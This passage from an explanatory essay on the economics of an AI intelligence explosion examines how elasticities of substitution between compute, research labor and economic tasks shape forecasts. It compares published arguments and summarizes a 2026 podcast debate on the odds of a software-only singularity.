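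| Whitfill and Wu | Research labor and experiment compute | The same pair | 2.58 or about 0 | Compute is either a minor constraint or a strict limit |
| Tadepalli | Automated and human-only research tasks | Capital and labor | 0.61 | An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulated draws |

The values 0.3, 0.7 and 0.61 differ because they come from different studies of capital and labor. Nobody has compared bottlenecks in research with those in the whole economy, so using 0.61 for research tasks and 0.3 for the whole economy doesn't show that research has weaker bottlenecks.

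Borrowing a value of σ is sometimes harmless. Tadepalli's baseline result holds for any σ from 0 to 1, but in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model, lowering σ from 1 to 0.9 removes the 13 percent threshold.

The arguments also hold different inputs fixed. Erdil and Barnett fix the supply of compute, while Tadepalli fixes the number of human researchers and the stock of inference chips. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines eventually take over every task, so no essential input stays fixed. A σ below 1 imposes a ceiling only if some necessary input stops growing. Authors who agree on σ can therefore still disagree about whether growth has a limit.

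### Two limits on the same research

An example shows how the research-task elasticity and the compute elasticity interact. Suppose research labor and experiments each account for half of an AI company's research costs, and automated research work rises 1,000-fold while the numbers of experiments and human researchers stay the same.

If half the research tasks still need people and the research-task elasticity is 0.5, total research labor L only doubles:

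L = 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5) ≈ 2

If AI does every task, L rises 1,000-fold. We then use the CES formula again to combine L with the fixed experiments. Research speed is L^0.5 if the compute elasticity is 1, and 1/(0.5/L + 0.5) if the elasticity is 0.5. The table gives the speed as a multiple of its starting level, with Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate for comparison.

| | Compute elasticity 0.5 | Compute elasticity 1 | Compute elasticity 2.58 |
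|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks stay human | 1.33 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| AI does every task | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

The compute elasticity hardly matters when humans still do half the tasks. Once AI does all of them, it determines whether the increase is twofold or 330-fold. Full automation has a large effect if the compute elasticity is 1 or more, but not if it is 0.5. So neither elasticity is more important in general.

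### Faster research and GDP

Even the 32-fold case need not raise GDP much at first. At that speed, an AI company makes a year's worth of progress in about 11 days, but builders and nurses work no faster than before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that information technology is about 1 percent of the economy. As in Jones and Tonetti's calculation for software, even infinite productivity in such a small part of the economy would add little to GDP, about 1 percent if the economy elasticity is 0.5.

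GDP could rise much more later if the improved AI could do work that people do now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Algorithms can accelerate without broad capabilities doing so. Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement by 1.2 percent, but also makes broad capabilities 0.3 percent less responsive to algorithms. Algorithms then improve at an increasing rate, because 1.2 is above 1. But 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows.

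Patel expects progress in AI research to carry over to other abilities, as it has before. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, and it proved useful for generating images. But Patel also says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and still can't do a video editor's job, so progress carries over to some kinds of work more than others.

AI companies can buy more chips without waiting for GDP to grow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, output can mean the revenue of a single AI company instead of GDP. If that company's revenue grows tenfold, it can pay for many more experiments even if GDP barely changes. So slow GDP growth doesn't justify assuming that hardware is fixed.

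### Crossed arguments

Some arguments use evidence about one pair of inputs to draw a conclusion about another. One uses complementarity in the whole economy as evidence against a software intelligence explosion. The blog Noahpinion, for instance, describes an intelligence explosion already under way in a world that remains much the same. The lack of change may mean that the elasticity of substitution in the economy is low, or that businesses adopt AI slowly. But a shortage of electricians doesn't stop an AI company from improving its algorithms. A skeptic needs to identify something scarce within AI research, as Erdil and Barnett did when they pointed to experiments.

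The reverse mistake is to predict fast GDP growth directly from a fast software loop. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Anton Shenk, 2026) describes how automated research could raise annual GDP growth from 2 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the tenth. This could happen if AI's discoveries made every task more productive, including those only people can do. If AI mainly discovers better AI algorithms, the effect on GDP also depends on the economy elasticity and on how many new tasks AI can take over.

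Experiments may still be scarce after research is fully automated, although people also offer full automation as an answer to a shortage of compute. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites him as an example of treating full automation as sufficient. In the table above, if the compute elasticity is 0.5, automating every task raises the speed of research only from 1.33 times its starting level to 2 times. Forethought's 2025 argument therefore still needs an assumption about compute even though it starts from full automation, and it uses an elasticity of 1.

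Even specialists can misunderstand one another about compute. In a discussion of an Epoch AI article that asked whether compute would be a major bottleneck, a reader thought the question should have been about training compute, because experiment compute would obviously be a bottleneck. The author had meant both, and suggested asking instead how likely it is that training becomes more than 100,000 times as efficient in under a year. Forecasters can answer that without first agreeing on what a bottleneck is.

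### Computers' income share and AI companies' budgets

Computers' share of US business income has fallen as computing became cheaper, which points to a σ below 1. But at AI companies, compute's share of spending has risen, which points to a σ above 1 if research can use computing power of any kind.

Both figures can be right, because the national figure concerns computers and everything else that businesses use, while the company figure concerns computers and AI researchers. Computers' falling share of national income is therefore not evidence that a chip shortage would hold back AI research, and OpenAI's large spending on chips is not evidence that software can replace plumbers.

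Computers' share of national income may soon rise. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (August 2026) and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed the consequences of more than $10 trillion of investment in AI by the end of the decade. A rise in the share won't by itself show that σ is above 1, because computers may be taking over new tasks.

The same interview suggests another possible reason. Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid other buyers because they earn more from each chip. As companies that rely heavily on compute grow relative to the rest of the economy, computers' share of national income can rise even if σ is below 1 within every company. A similar shift of business between plants raises Oberfield and Raval's estimate of σ for manufacturing. If chips became more expensive, a rising share would point to complements.

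### When a number can move between pairs

Sometimes a proof justifies using one pair's elasticity for another. Tadepalli starts with an elasticity between research tasks and derives the elasticity between human researchers and AI labor. The two are equal as long as the share of tasks AI can do is below

X/(L + X)

where L is human labor and X is AI labor, both in researcher-equivalents. For example, if a company has 100 researchers and AI labor equivalent to 300 more, the threshold is 75 percent. If AI can do 60 percent of tasks, the elasticity between human and AI labor is 0.61, the same as between tasks. If AI can do 90 percent, people work alongside it on some of the same tasks. An extra researcher then adds as much as an equivalent amount of AI labor, so the two are perfect substitutes for small changes. A company's spending on staff and AI labor can therefore reveal the research-task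 elasticity only below the threshold.

A proved bound, such as Jones and Tonetti's upper limit on the elasticity between tasks (σ), supports the claim that weak links matter, but not a forecast that requires σ to be 0.3.

An elasticity can also carry over if two activities have the same production function, as Jones and Tonetti assume for research and the rest of the economy. Comparing cost shares is a rough check on that assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data in which labor accounts for around 70 percent of research and development spending, close to its share of about two-thirds in the economy as a whole. At OpenAI in 2024, however, salaries were only about 41 percent of combined spending on salaries and research compute. Equal shares don't prove that the elasticities are equal, but a large difference is a reason to doubt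 that an AI company's research resembles the rest of the economy.

An author who has neither a proof nor a shared production function can still use a borrowed number as a starting guess, but should say so and check whether the conclusion holds over a wide range of values. Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that their evidence was weak, and Davidson calculated how the cap on research speed would vary across economists' estimates.

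*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also borrows openly. It uses labor's 70 percent share of research spending to set the influence of cognitive labor, including AI labor, while acknowledging that cognitive labor and human labor are not the same. This 0.7 is a cost share, which a reader could easily confuse with Epoch AI's σ of 0.7. The paper's formula is Cobb–Douglas, so σ is 1, and a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor raises research effort 126-fold. With the same cost share and a σ of 0.7, research effort would rise only about 13-fold.

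### Disagreements that σ would not settle

The main disagreements may be about questions other than σ. Shenk compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. He attributes the differences to three questions: which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions allow businesses to use it, and whether it can automate innovation.

The share of tasks AI can do may matter more than how well those tasks substitute for other work. According to Shenk, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI will affect at most 5 percent of output. By the ceiling formula, GDP could then rise by at most about 2 percent if σ is 0.3, or about 5 percent if σ is 0.5. If AI could do half of the economy's work, those limits would rise to 35 percent and 100 percent, respectively.

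Slow adoption also reduces the share of work AI does, without changing σ. Regulation or liability may force a hospital to keep paying radiologists to read scans even if an AI system reads them better. How much such delays hold back the economy still depends on σ. Shenk's skeptical scenario includes Baumol's cost disease, which requires σ to be below 1.

In AI research, a low σ matters less if AI also makes ideas easier to find. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better research directions, which would raise λ. If φ rose above 1, progress could explode even if experiments were a strict bottleneck.

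The returns to research might also be lower than they look. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson discusses innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore come from making training runs larger, which a company with fixed hardware could not keep doing.

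Suppose measured returns to research, r, are 1.2, but a third of the measured progress came from larger training runs. The correct r is then 0.8, which is too low for an explosion at any σ. Davidson thinks the actual error is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time.

Data may be another constraint. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, than model design did. The main advances were better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

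If that continues, more research labor can produce better data. But if AI needs data that only human experts or real-world experience can provide, data is a separate input with its own elasticity, and none of the six arguments includes an estimate of that elasticity. Davidson argues in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that a shortage of data would not stop an intelligence explosion.

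Algorithms can also be complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each initially uses half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. This is equivalent to a CES function with σ = 0.5, but here the inputs are two kinds of software. The result would be a temporary "growth spurt", which observers could mistake for the start of an explosion.

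### The November 2026 debate

Several of these disagreements came up in a conversation that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His guests were Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. They mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

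Erdil said the main difference was how much each of them believed in a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving by many orders of magnitude with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. He gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. His doubts that AI could improve this much with fixed compute concern the compute elasticity, as they did in his 2025 post with Barnett, while fixed data is a separate constraint.

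Kokotajlo argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and thought it slightly more likely than not that they would do so in 2027. That claim is about the tasks that still need people, so it bears on the research-task elasticity, but it doesn't resolve Erdil's doubts about compute.

Kokotajlo treated the acceleration after full automation as a separate and uncertain step, though he thought a large acceleration more likely than not. Whether it happens depends on the compute elasticity and on diminishing returns. He also expected AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data, to disappear as progress accelerated. That could help sustain an explosion, but the acceleration would have to begin while AI still had those weaknesses.

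People can give the same overall probability of an explosion and still disagree about each step. Someone who gives full automation a 40 percent chance and a subsequent explosion a 50 percent chance arrives at 20 percent overall. So does someone who puts those chances at 80 and 25 percent. A better estimate of the compute elasticity would change only the probability of an explosion after automation.

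The definition of an explosion matters too. Erdil gave ten years of progress in six months as a rough example of one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which the transcript links to, estimates about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years of progress within one year and about a 10 percent chance within four months. These estimates assume that AI has already automated AI research, but Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20 percent doesn't. Taken literally, his estimate implies at least as much optimism about the software loop as Forethought's, though he was speaking loosely. Forethought's estimate rises to about 60 percent for three years of progress in one year.

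Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025, he had told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI might be able to do everything a remote worker can do around 2045. Both dates are forecasts of which tasks AI will be able to do, not estimates of σ. If people still do essential work in the late 2030s, the economy elasticity will affect how fast GDP grows until then, even if a software explosion has already happened.

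### Questions to ask of any such argument

- Which two inputs is the conclusion about, and which two did someone actually measure?
- Is the number σ, ρ or a share of costs?
- If the number comes from another pair, is there a proof, a bound or a shared production function that justifies using it? If there is only a bound, does it point in the direction the argument needs?
- What does the argument hold fixed, and could people change jobs or companies buy more chips?
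- How large a change did the data cover, and how large is the change in the forecast?
- Does "progress" mean better algorithms, more capable AI or higher GDP?
- Would the conclusion change if σ were 0.3, 1 or 2.5? If not, which assumption does it depend on?
- If the argument removes one bottleneck, what is the next one?
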